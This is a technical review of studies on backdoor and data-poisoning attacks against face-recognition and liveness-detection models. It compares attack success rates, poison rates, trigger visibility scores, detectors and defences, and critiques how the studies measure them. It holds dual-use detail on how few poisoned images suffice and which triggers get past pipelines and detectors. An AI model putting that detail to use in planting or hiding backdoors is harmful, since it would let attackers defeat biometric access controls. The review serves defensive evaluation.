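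The relabelled all-to-one attack added a trigger to 5% of the training photographs and changed their labels to a single target. One trigger was a small patch of random noise, and another was a faint sine wave across the whole face. The attack success rate was at or close to 100%.

The attack was much less reliable when the researchers kept the correct labels and added the trigger only to the target's own photographs. On ResNet50, one of the five extractors, the ASR across seven test collections was at most 2.5% for the noise patch and between 6.0% and 22.8% for the sine wave. They poisoned 30% of the target's photographs, which is about 20 images for a person with the average number in MS1MV2, compared with about 290,000 in the relabelled attack.

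Master-face attacks, which aim to make a triggered face match everyone, mostly failed. The researchers added the trigger to photographs of many people and shuffled the labels. Attack success rates peaked at 15.2%, and the highest came from the models that had learned ordinary recognition least well, so some of those matches may have been ordinary mistakes.

On MobileFaceNet and ResNet50, master-face training with the noise patch and shuffled labels gave an ASR of 0.0%. But when the researchers tested the same models with an all-to-one attack, putting the patch on both faces, the models matched 100% of different-person pairs. Shuffled labels make the trigger useless for predicting any particular person, so the models may have learned to place all triggered faces together, away from other faces.

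The earlier master-key experiment by Guo and colleagues had a much higher ASR, but a later summary overstates the result. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives an ASR above 90% and a benign accuracy of 94% at a poison rate of 1%. No single test at that poison rate produced both figures. The summary seems to combine the accuracy on LFW with the ASR on YouTube Faces.

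### How much of the success belongs to the backdoor

Le Roux and colleagues' table of these success rates has no ASR for the clean extractors, so it does not show how often the trigger alone causes a match. Other tests in their study suggest that this rate depends heavily on which trigger is used.

In the whole-system tests, the extractor was clean and the backdoor was in another component. The five clean extractors matched 0.5% to 11.5% of different-person pairs when both faces had a noise patch, and 21.0% to 95.5% when both had the sine wave. RobFaceNet had the highest sine-wave rate, and the relabelled sine-wave backdoor raised it only from 95.5% to 95.7%.

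The comparison is imperfect because the clean extractors processed printed or on-screen faces, while the backdoored ones processed live faces. But the low rates with the noise patch show that printed and on-screen faces do not all match each other. The sine wave probably covers enough of each face to make an unmodified model match different people.

The baseline is even higher for a mask pattern optimised on clean extractors. Clean models matched at least 99.7% of live different-person pairs when both faces carried the mask. A MobileFaceNet backdoored with this kind of mask had an ASR of 100% even when the training labels were correct, but a clean one would probably have scored about the same. The noise-patch results are therefore the best evidence that the extractors learned a backdoor.

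### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the thresholds. Le Roux and colleagues report benign errors at FMRs of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but they report attack success at an average threshold for each model, not at a fixed FMR. A separate test suggests their thresholds were loose. MobileFaceNets with master-face backdoors matched 1.9% to 3.4% of ordinary pairs of different people, and the corresponding RobFaceNets matched 7.9% to 9.0%.

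The attacks that Voth and colleagues tested also look strong at similarly loose settings. Their FaceNet with the hat trigger had an ASR of 78.1% at an FMR of 1% and 98.7% at an FMR of 10%. ArcFace with the same trigger and 100 identities reached 96.0% and 100%. To compare the two studies fairly, we would need Le Roux and colleagues' success rates at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Those rates might still be close to 100% if triggered faces have almost identical vectors, but results at an average threshold can't confirm this. A stricter threshold could only lower the already weak results for master faces.

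The results on ordinary faces differ much more. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the eight backdoored ResNet50 models that Le Roux and colleagues trained had an FNMR between 5.1% and 5.5% on IJB-B, a large face-recognition benchmark. The FaceNet model in the hat experiment had an FNMR of 44.6% on LFW, which is mostly easy for current models.

The number of people in the training data is a likely reason. A model trained to separate only 100 people can ignore many features that distinguish strangers, whereas a model trained on 85,742 identities needs most of them. The hat experiments partly support this explanation. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, FaceNet's FNMR on ordinary photographs fell from 92.7% with 5 identities to 42.6% with 75, but it was 44.6% with 100, so adding a few more people might not have helped much.

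The studies also define success differently. Voth and colleagues measure how well the model links the trigger to a target identity. Le Roux and colleagues compare two triggered faces and do not require either to resemble the target. Their criterion may be easier to meet, since two faces with the same patch can match because the patch dominates both vectors.

Training both attacks on the same collection, first with 100 people and then with all 85,742, would help separate these explanations. Until then, the results of Le Roux and colleagues are the better guide to modern extractors, because their backdoored models could still recognise ordinary faces. An attacker who poisons a large training set does not appear to need a special loss function. Later tests in the study also succeeded with far fewer poisoned images.

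### Whether the backdoor harmed ordinary recognition

With the relabelled noise-patch backdoor, MobileFaceNet's FNMR on IJB-B rose from 15.3% to 20.1% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, which would mean 48 more failures in 1,000 genuine attempts. This harm is hard to see in LFW accuracy, which fell only from 99.6% to 99.5%.

With the same attack, GhostFaceNet's FNMR fell from 30.7% to 26.3%. The 70 extra epochs of training could have caused either change without a backdoor, so these results don't show that the backdoor caused damage that LFW could not detect.

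The failed attacks are an approximate control. In the noise-patch attack that kept the correct labels, the extractors were trained for the same 70 extra epochs, with very few poisoned images. Their ASR was at most 0.3% on LFW and at most 6.0% on any of the seven collections. The table compares their FNMR on IJB-B with that of the clean models and the models with a working backdoor, all at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

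| Extractor | Clean model | Extra training, failed backdoor | Extra training, working backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 15.3% | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| ResNet50 | 10.6% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 24.2% | 17.9% | 25.8% |

For MobileFaceNet, nearly all of the increase also appears when the backdoor fails, so the extra training or chance explains it better than the backdoor does. For RobFaceNet, by contrast, the FNMR with the working backdoor was only 1.6 points higher than the clean model's, but 7.9 points higher than that of the model with the same extra training.

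Even that larger difference is weak evidence of harm. Another RobFaceNet, trained for the master-face attack with relabelled noise patches, also matched 100% of different-person pairs when both faces carried the patch. Its FNMR was 17.7%, slightly lower than the FNMR of the model with the failed backdoor. A working backdoor therefore does not always increase the FNMR, and differences of several points may come from variation between training runs.

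AUC would not have shown these differences. All three RobFaceNets in the table have an AUC of 99.2% on IJB-B, although their FNMRs range from 17.9% to 25.8%.

Clean extractors trained for the same 70 extra epochs on unpoisoned data would be a better control. Running them on triggered faces at the same false match rate would also provide the missing baseline for the attack success rate.

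## Stealth that benign accuracy does not measure

Benign accuracy measures only how accurately a backdoored model recognizes ordinary faces, even with perfect controls. Someone could also discover the backdoor by spotting poisoned images in the training data, noticing the trigger on the attacker's face, or running a detection tool. Researchers use "stealth" for avoiding each of these as well as for preserving benign accuracy, so the word has at least four meanings.

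| Meaning of stealth | Who might notice the backdoor | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model works normally on ordinary faces | An owner testing the model | Benign accuracy, or FMR and FNMR |
| The attacker alters little training data | Someone checking the data | Poison rate |
| People overlook the trigger | A guard, or someone checking the data | Image-similarity scores, human inspection |
| Detectors do not flag the model or its inputs | A defender running a detector | Detection rate and false alarm rate |

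A backdoor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. ISSBA's hidden pattern, for example, lowered benign accuracy far more than a visible patch did. Chen and colleagues' purple sunglasses attack needed only 57 poisoned images, but anyone can see the sunglasses. Sun and colleagues list naturalness, stealthiness and resistance to defences as separate goals for an attack. Their definition of stealthiness includes a low poison rate, yet their makeup attack poisons 10% of the training data. Zehavi and colleagues' weight edits need neither poisoned images nor a trigger, so two of the four measures do not apply to them.

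### How few poisoned images are enough

Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poison rate of their relabelled attack in steps from the original 5% and measured the ASR on seven test collections. They used MobileFaceNet and the noise patch. The image counts in the table below are calculated from the 5.8 million photographs in the training collection and the batch size of 1,024.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Average per batch | ASR, lowest to highest of seven collections |
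|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5 | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.5 | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.1 | 0.4% to 4.2% |

At a poison rate of 0.0001, the model seems to have learned nothing about the trigger. In a separate test with a similar patch, a clean MobileFaceNet matched 2.9% of different-person pairs, which is within the range in the last row.

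Le Roux and colleagues attribute the collapse to long gaps between poisoned images during training. The model adjusts its weights after each batch of photographs, and if many batches in a row contain no poisoned image, it forgets what it learned from the last poisoned image. At a poison rate of 0.0001, about nine batches in ten contain none. But at 0.0005 about six in ten contain none, and the attack still worked almost perfectly, so gaps would matter only if they were long. Another explanation may be that 580 poisoned images are too few. Training with larger batches at the same poison rate would help separate the two explanations, because it would shorten the gaps without adding poisoned images.

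The limit varies between models. Chen and colleagues backdoored a closed-set classifier with 57 images, which were also about 0.01% of its training data.

Testing several poison rates is more informative than testing one. A test at 0.05 alone would give an ASR of 100% but would not show that the attack works with a hundredth as many images. If the only rate tested were 0.0001, MobileFaceNet might appear to resist the attack. The full series shows that the attack becomes effective somewhere between 580 and 2,900 poisoned images. It also gives a rough idea of how much the ASR varies by chance. On all seven collections, the ASR was lower at 0.001 than at 0.0005, by up to 3.4 points. More poisoned images should not weaken the attack, so differences of this size probably come from variation between training runs.

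Poisoned images can be easy to find even when the poison rate is low. The average person in this collection has about 68 photographs. At a rate of 0.0005, the attack adds about 2,900 photographs under the target's name, more than 40 times the average, and anyone who counted the photographs under each name would probably notice. Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and capping the number of photographs of each. In a collection of this size, a cap of 500 would keep the poison rate of an attack with one target below 0.0001.

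### Whether people notice the trigger

To measure visibility, researchers usually compare each triggered image with the original. The simplest common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *3S-Attack* (2025) defines as

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The score is in decibels (dB), and a higher score means the images are more alike.

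Making a trigger fainter can also lower its ASR. *IU* (2026), which presents an attack on image classifiers, tested triggers with visibility scores from 26 to 34 dB. At 28 dB the trigger was barely visible and the ASR was high. At 32 and 34 dB it was harder to see, but the ASR fell. A paper's visibility score and ASR should therefore come from the same setting.

PSNR does not depend on where the changes are. Suppose a photograph has 100 × 100 pixels, and an attacker changes every pixel in a 10 × 10 patch by 100 levels. The patch covers 1% of the image, so the MSE is 0.01 × 100² = 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. Changing every pixel in the photograph by 10 levels gives the same MSE and PSNR. Most people would immediately notice the patch on someone's forehead, but they might not notice that a photograph is slightly too bright.

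The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average pixel values of the two images, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which is higher when light and dark areas fall in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) calculates the index for each block of the image and averages the results. If the photograph in the example has 100 blocks and the patch fills one of them, the average is still 0.99 when that block scores 0.

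This weakness affects published comparisons. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) describes a patch trigger as easy to distinguish by eye and its own trigger as imperceptible, but on traffic signs the patch scored better on SSIM and MSE.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is meant to imitate human judgement. It passes both images through a neural network, often AlexNet, and compares the network's internal responses. Identical images score 0, and larger differences score higher. But LPIPS can also miss a patch. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) tested seven kinds of trigger on models that edit images, and the patch had the lowest score on all four test collections, between 0.004 and 0.007. Random noise scored between 0.05 and 0.08. The paper suggests that LPIPS may be less sensitive to small local changes that have no meaning.

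There is no agreed LPIPS score below which a trigger counts as invisible. *I2I Backdoor* describes scores below 0.08 as high stealthiness, while *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers scores below 0.29 well within the imperceptible range.

Human inspection tests stealth more directly. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) measured how often triggered images fooled people, and the rates ranged from 4.9% for an older attack to 49.5% for the paper's own. BadEncoder, another older attack, also had a relatively low rate, even though its average LPIPS of 0.077 in one set of tests would meet either of the two standards above. Its PSNR was only about 14 dB, so whether an attack looks stealthy can depend on the score used.

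These results come mainly from pictures of objects, scenes and traffic signs, and faces pose further problems. Sun and colleagues point out that people notice even subtle changes to a face, but PSNR and SSIM give a change near the eyes the same weight as an equal change in the background. Ordinary objects such as glasses also score badly on both because they change many pixels by a large amount, though a guard would see nothing odd about a visitor wearing them. All three scores also require the original photograph for comparison, which the guard does not have.

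Sun and colleagues use LPIPS when they train their makeup generator, to limit how much it alters each face. Their main comparison with other attacks lists only ASR and benign accuracy beside example images, so readers have to judge from the pictures how natural the makeup looks. A better test would show people faces wearing makeup, some with the trigger and some without, and ask which ones look suspicious. Their instructions would matter too, because someone told to look for tampering will find more of it than a guard watching a queue.

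### Comparing two models to find a backdoor

A backdoored model and an independently trained model should agree on ordinary faces and disagree on faces that show the trigger. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to detect backdoors in embedding models.

The two models represent faces differently, so their vectors cannot be compared directly. A translator, which is a single linear layer, converts one model's vectors into the other's format. Training it takes about 13,000 face photographs, without names. The system then passes each new photograph through both models, translates one vector and computes its cosine similarity to the other. It flags the photograph if the similarity is below a threshold.

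The tests used FaceNet, with and without backdoors, and a ready-made model from InsightFace. Each backdoor made the model mistake one person (the impostor) for another (the victim) when the impostor's photograph contained a trigger. For such a photograph, the backdoored model produces a vector like the victim's, while the other model still produces one like the impostor's, so the similarity between the two vectors falls.

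Unnervik and colleagues kept only backdoored models that scored at least about 80% on four measures: the usual ASR and benign accuracy, plus accuracy on ordinary photographs of the impostor and of the victim. They added the last two because some models with high ASR and benign accuracy could no longer recognise one of these two people. The filter left 23 models with a large checkerboard trigger and six with a small square one.

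The threshold determines how often the detector wrongly flags clean photographs. The table shows how many triggered photographs the detector missed at three thresholds, across ten combinations of models and triggers.

| Clean photographs wrongly flagged | Triggered photographs missed, average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5% to 91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6% to 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% to 12.8% |

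Suppose 1,000 genuine visitors and one attacker come to a door each day. At the 1% setting, the system would raise about ten false alarms and catch the attacker about 78% of the time. At the 5% setting, it would catch the attacker about 96% of the time but raise about 50 false alarms a day, and guards might begin to ignore the alarms.

At the 5% setting, the detector also flags some triggered photographs when neither model has a backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues showed the triggered photographs to pairs of clean models, and the detector flagged between 13% and 31% of them, so the patch itself must have made the models disagree. At the 1% setting, it flagged at most 4.2%, so nearly all the detections at that setting depend on the backdoor.

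Unnervik and colleagues say the method does not need a model known to be clean, and their results support this, although Le Roux and colleagues write that it needs at least one. In two of the ten model pairs, both models had backdoors. At the 1% setting, the detector missed 31.2% of triggered photographs for one of these pairs, which is above the overall average, and 12.2% for the other, which is below it. The two models in each pair had different backdoors, so the results do not cover pairs that share a backdoor.

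Unnervik and colleagues expect the method to work best against the strongest attacks, because the closer the backdoored model's output is to the victim's vector, the more it should differ from the other model's output. If they are right, a backdoor with a higher ASR is easier to detect this way, but they have not tested this directly.

Model pairing checks photographs as they arrive, so it cannot show that a model is free of backdoors before the model is used. On clean photographs, the similarity scores were almost the same with and without a backdoor, so an owner who tested model pairing on clean photographs alone would learn no more about the backdoor than from benign accuracy.

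Other detectors examine the model before anyone uses it. The accessory search in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* caught 94% of backdoored classifiers but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored. The paper describes a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks. A rate of 94% cannot come from ten networks, so it is unclear how many networks that figure covers, and the false alarm rate is only a rough estimate.

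Edited weights can also leave a statistical trace, but finding no trace does not prove that a model is clean.

### Measuring a defence

A defence that made a classifier choose names at random would reduce the ASR to almost nothing, but the classifier would be useless. Sun and colleagues observed a less extreme case with a defence that removes suspicious channels (groups of connected units inside the network). The defence weakened the makeup attack, so it would have looked successful judged by ASR alone, but it severely reduced accuracy on ordinary faces.

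Researchers who test a defence should therefore report the ASR and benign accuracy of the same model with and without the defence. They should also apply it to a clean model, because most owners who use it will have no backdoor to remove and will experience only its drawbacks.

Le Roux and colleagues propose a defence for owners who train their own extractor on data they do not trust. They noticed that a model trained from scratch usually learns to match triggered faces faster than it learns ordinary people. Their method, Early Identity Pruning, tracks how accurately the model predicts each person in the training data. After every 500 batches, it removes the person the model predicts best, until it has removed ten. The pruning finishes within the first pass through the data, which takes about 5,700 batches.

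In tests on five extractors, the ASR was zero after batch 3,000. It should stay at zero for the rest of training, because removing the target's name also removes every poisoned image the attacker placed under it. The method discards the data of only nine innocent people out of 85,742, or about 0.01%.

The effect on benign accuracy is less clear. Le Roux and colleagues say the protected models are "on par" with a normally trained one. But they also conclude that their backdoors did not affect performance on ordinary faces, although MobileFaceNet's FNMR rose by almost five points in one of those experiments. "On par" could cover a similar change, so the FNMR of each protected model at a fixed FMR would be better evidence. The ASR at several poison rates would also help, because at a rate of 0.05 the target has far more photographs than anyone else and the model, unsurprisingly, learns that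 name first.

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called TrueBiometric that inspects the images instead of the model. It prompts five commercial AI models that can interpret images, all available in mid-2025, to check each image for signs of tampering, such as stickers, digital patches or unnatural makeup. If at least three of them detect something suspicious, the system flags the image and adds calculated noise to cancel the trigger.

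The researchers tested 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of objects and animals.

| Collection | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |
| LFW (faces) | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 (1.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 (2.2%) |

The paper reports this as 100% detection, but only 27 of the poisoned images show faces. By the Rule of 3, the true miss rate on similar faces could be as high as 11%. The request also listed lipstick and eyeshadow as possible signs, and makeup was one of the study's two kinds of trigger. A trigger the request did not describe might be harder to find.

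The vote hides large differences between the five models. On PubFig, one made no mistakes, while another wrongly flagged 48% of the clean photographs and missed three of the ten poisoned ones.

Wahida and colleagues also report that the noise corrected every poisoned image, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems. The method starts with the correct name for each image and adjusts the pixels until a classifier trained only on clean data outputs that name. A deployed system does not have the correct name, because its task is to identify the person. The clean classifier also has no backdoor, so it cannot show whether the corrected image would still activate one. The researchers assume a defender with no verified clean data, who could not train such a classifier.

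The largest change the corrections made to any pixel averaged 22% of the full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on LFW, although the paper calls the changes visually imperceptible.

These results are counts of images, so they do not translate directly into a face-recognition model's ASR and benign accuracy. If a door-entry system turned away every flagged visitor, and its classifier had a benign accuracy of 98%, it would recognise and admit only about 92.5% of genuine users at PubFig's false alarm rate, assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. Wahida and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about zero because the correction step left the classifier's answers unchanged on a sample of clean images. To test that claim for a door-entry system, they would have to run the correction without the true names and measure ASR and benign accuracy on a backdoored model.

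## From a single model to a working system

Most of the attack success rates so far were measured on a single model, using photographs already cropped to the face. A working system starts with a whole camera image and passes it through several models, and an attack can fail at any of them.

In the systems that Le Roux and colleagues tested, a face detector first finds the face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software uses the landmarks to rotate and crop the face to a standard position. A liveness model then classifies whether the image shows a live person or a spoof, such as a printed photograph or a video on a screen. If the face passes, the extractor turns it into a vector, and the system compares that vector with the enrolled ones. The researchers combined two face detectors, two liveness models and five extractors into 20 systems,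 with at most one backdoored model in each.

Backdoored liveness models show how far a result for one model can overstate an attack's success in the whole system. These backdoors are meant to make the model accept a spoof that shows the trigger. The figures below are for the liveness model AENet, first alone and then in a system with the MobileNetV1 face detector and the MobileFaceNet extractor.

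| Trigger | Triggered spoofs accepted, model alone | Triggered spoofs accepted, in the system | Ordinary spoofs accepted, in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 100% | 97.7% | 14.4% |
| Glasses | 100% | 86.6% | 21.0% |
| Noise patch | 99.9% | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| Optimised patch | 100% | 7.0% | 7.9% |

The four backdoors looked equally strong when tested alone, but in the working system the optimised patch did no better than no trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment destroys the patch's fine detail.

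### The survival rate

To measure success in the whole system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply the rates at which triggered faces get through each stage:

survival rate = detection rate × liveness acceptance rate × false match rate

For the relabelled noise-patch backdoor in MobileFaceNet, this gives

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 19.8%

The extractor matches 97.8% of different-person pairs when both faces carry the patch, but the attack on the full system succeeds only about a fifth of the time. Nearly all of the drop comes from the liveness model, which rejects about four in five photographs of live people as spoofs when a patch is pasted onto the face.

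The first factor is the face detector's average precision, which summarises how many faces the detector finds and how many of its detections are wrong, so it is not exactly a probability. This hardly matters at 99.0%, but one attack in the study had an average precision of 78.3%, so its survival rate is less certain.

Multiplying the stages' rates is reasonable if each rate covers only the faces that passed the previous stage. The results suggest that the researchers calculated them this way. With the same face detector and extractor, the false match rate (FMR) on ordinary faces was 3.8% with one liveness model and 4.0% with the other. Changing the liveness model could affect that rate only by changing which faces reached the extractor.

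However, a match needs two faces, and the formula applies the detection and liveness checks to only one of them. It therefore gives the attacker's chance of getting in after an insider has already enrolled with the trigger. If the insider has to pass the same checks, independently and in a single attempt, the chance that the whole plan works is

(0.990 × 0.205)² × 0.978 ≈ 4.0%

This 4% is an illustrative calculation from the published rates, not a result of the study. If an insider could keep trying, each attempt would pass both checks about 20% of the time, so at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. The published survival rate is a good estimate for a system that allows many enrolment attempts or has no liveness check during enrolment.

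The survival rate can also make an attack look weaker than it is. For the noise-patch backdoor in the liveness model, the rate is only 1.2%, because the unmodified extractor matched 2.9% of different-person pairs carrying the patch. But an attacker could hold up a printed photograph of an enrolled employee with the patch on it. The extractor would then compare two pictures of the same person, which it is supposed to match. If it always matched them, the attack would succeed about 43% of the time.

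### High match rates without a backdoored extractor

Attacks reached match rates near 98% both with a backdoored extractor and with an unmodified one, so a rate that high is not strong evidence of a backdoor in the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues obtained all of these results with the same combination of MobileNetV1, AENet and MobileFaceNet.

| Attack | Backdoored model | False match rate | Survival rate |
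|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch, relabelled | Extractor | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Mask, relabelled | Extractor | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| FIBA mask | None | 97.1% | 23.6% |
| Sine wave that shifts the landmarks | Face detector | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Patch that the system takes for a face | Face detector | 99.7% | 58.1% |

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), in which an insider enrols wearing an optimised mask pattern. Despite its name, FIBA changes neither the model nor its training data.

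Le Roux and colleagues optimised their version of the mask on four extractors other than MobileFaceNet. On MobileFaceNet, it still worked almost as well as a backdoor trained on a mask of the same shape. The backdoor had a lower survival rate than the optimised mask because fewer of its faces passed the liveness model.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested FIBA on six face-recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, and report success rates of up to 100%, including on devices with liveness checks. Because these are maximum rates, they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. The survival rate of 23.6% in the table suggests that a liveness check can stop most attempts, at least for this version of the mask.

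The landmark attack makes the face detector report landmarks rotated by 30 degrees. Alignment then turns the face the wrong way, and the extractor receives a kind of image that was absent from its training data. The sine wave alone accounts for much of the 98.3%, because the unmodified MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of different-person pairs that carried the wave and were aligned normally. Misalignment mattered much more on another extractor, IR-SE-50, where the wave alone gave 21.0% and the rotated landmarks gave 97.1%. Both comparisons are approximate, since the normally aligned faces were spoofs and the misaligned ones were live.

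In the last attack, the face detector reports the trigger itself as a face. The system then compares two pictures of the same pattern, so even an unmodified extractor should match them. The FMR of 99.7% therefore doesn't measure how well the extractor distinguishes people.

A tester who finds a high match rate in a complete system can find the cause by replacing one model at a time with a clean version. If the matches continue with a clean extractor, the cause is the trigger itself or an earlier stage.

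### How much depends on the liveness model

The same backdoor can be very dangerous in one system and nearly useless in another. The survival rates below are for three backdoors in a face detector built on ResNet50, again paired with an unmodified MobileFaceNet.

| Attack on the face detector | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave that shifts the landmarks | 90.6% | 1.4% |
| Patch that the system takes for a face | 62.3% | 8.6% |
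| Sine wave that the system takes for a face | 70.1% | 83.2% |

MobileNetV2 stops almost all of the misaligned faces but does worse than AENet against the third attack, so an owner cannot tell from one attack which liveness model is safer. MobileNetV2 also rejects more genuine users, accepting 83.6% of ordinary live faces compared with AENet's 94.4%.

Averages hide these differences. The first version of the study, from July 2025, gives the landmark attack with the sine wave an average survival rate of 36.5% over all the systems. The individual rates were mostly around 90% with AENet and around 1% with MobileNetV2, so their average should be about 45%. The lower figure is the product of the average rates at each stage:

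0.971 × 0.494 × 0.761 ≈ 36.5%

Multiplying average rates gives a different result from averaging the products when the rates are correlated. Here, the systems that let more misaligned faces through the liveness check also tended to have higher match rates. Averaging each system's survival rate would avoid this problem, although neither method describes an actual system.

Le Roux and colleagues also tried adding a model that rejects poor-quality photographs before the liveness check. The survival rate of the noise-patch backdoor rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. In the original test, the liveness model accepted 20.5% of detected faces, while in the new one about 54% passed both checks. An extra filter can only remove faces, so something else must have changed between the tests. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it does not show whether a quality check helps.

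### Benign accuracy across the whole system

The latest version of the study lists a false rejection rate of 96.0% for the clean AENet, but this figure is almost certainly the share of live faces that pass. The 2025 version lists it under "AR", apparently for acceptance rate, and AENet could hardly have reached its 95.3% accuracy when tested alone if it rejected 96% of live faces. The extractor's "false rejection rate" of 3.7% is also mislabelled, since the 2025 version gives it as the FMR.

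With the labels corrected, about 95% of genuine attempts (0.992 × 0.960) reach the matching stage with AENet. With MobileNetV2 and the same face detector, about 85% do. Benign accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) does not account for the genuine attempts lost before matching.

Le Roux and colleagues report how often ordinary photographs of different people match in the complete systems, but not how often two ordinary photographs of the same person do, so the second rate can only be estimated. On the IJB-B benchmark, the clean MobileFaceNet had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 7.3% at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. If its FNMR were the same in the complete system, about 88% of genuine attempts would succeed with AENet and 78% with MobileNetV2. The survival rates were measured at a much looser threshold, at which the extractor matched about one in 27 pairs of different people, so they might be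 lower in a real door-entry system.

A backdoor in the liveness model can also reduce benign accuracy before faces reach the extractor. The glasses backdoor lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy from 94.6% to 84.3%. Its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, rose only from 4.5% to 5.5%, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from a shift in the scores, which a new threshold could correct.

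Liveness research has its own names for these errors. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) define APCER as the highest false acceptance rate across spoof types and BPCER as the share of live faces rejected. They measure benign performance by ACER, the average of the two, where lower is better. Their attack hides features of one chosen spoof image in photographs of live faces, so that the trained model accepts that spoof as live. The table shows results for their own method on two liveness models, STDN and PatchNet.

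| Liveness model and dataset | Injection rate | ACER before | ACER after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

ACER rose by more than six points in the STDN test, although Iwamatsu and colleagues write that it hardly changed. The PatchNet result on SiW is better evidence of a stealthy attack. Even there, ACER would stay the same if the rejection rate for live faces rose by four points and the acceptance rate for spoofs fell by four.

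The injection rates are also very high, and the tests do not go past the liveness model. To open a door, the chosen spoof would still have to match an enrolled person.

### Tests with real objects

Pasting a trigger onto a stored photograph avoids the problems of lighting, angle and camera quality. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) say that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) got mixed results with real glasses and used a small set of images.

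In a larger test, Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, white tape, dot stickers and two temporary tattoos. They trained closed-set classifiers to recognise the volunteers, using networks that others had trained on faces.

On VGG16, the ASR for six of the seven objects rose quickly with the poison rate and levelled off at 98% or more, while benign accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Earrings, the seventh object, were much less effective. Even at a poison rate of 40%, their ASR was only 80%, and benign accuracy had fallen to 75%.

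The next table shows benign accuracy followed by ASR for four of the objects, at a poison rate of 25%.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 100%, 10% | 100%, 10% | 99%, 10% |
| Sunglasses | 100%, 100% | 99%, 94% | 100%, 100% |
| Bandana | 100%, 98% | 94%, 98% | 100%, 99% |
| White tape | 98%, 98% | 94%, 81% | 97%, 95% |
| Earrings | 92%, 69% | 63%, 85% | 89%, 58% |

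The 10% ASR for models without a backdoor follows from how the researchers averaged their results. They used each of the ten volunteers as the target in turn. A classifier gives every photograph exactly one of the ten names, so if all the photographs count for every target, the ten success rates add up to 100% and average 10%, however well or badly the model works. The variation between targets is more informative. Its standard deviation was at most one percentage point, so the models did not assign many extra photographs to any one name.

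If the other success rates also include the target's own photographs, they are slightly too high. The 69% for earrings on VGG16, for example, would drop to about 66% if only the other nine people were counted.

The highest ASR for earrings, 85% on DenseNet, came from a model that misidentified more than a third of ordinary faces.

Wenger and colleagues attributed the weakness of earrings as a trigger to their position. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99% to 81%. Poor image quality hindered the attack less: with sunglasses or a bandana, the ASR stayed high under some levels of blur, compression and noise that visibly reduced benign accuracy.

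These results are good evidence that a closed-set classifier can learn to react to a real object. They are weaker evidence about a working system, because there was no liveness check and the same ten people wore the objects in both the training and the test photographs.

The sticky-note test by Le Roux and colleagues is closer to real use. They photographed a beige sticky note from 20 angles and used the pictures to backdoor a MobileFaceNet. The backdoored model had an ASR of 100% on digital images. They then combined it with the MobileNetV1 face detector and AENet in one system, and photographed ten people with the note in nine sessions over two days.

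| Test | Success |
|---|---|
| Digital images, extractor alone | 100% |
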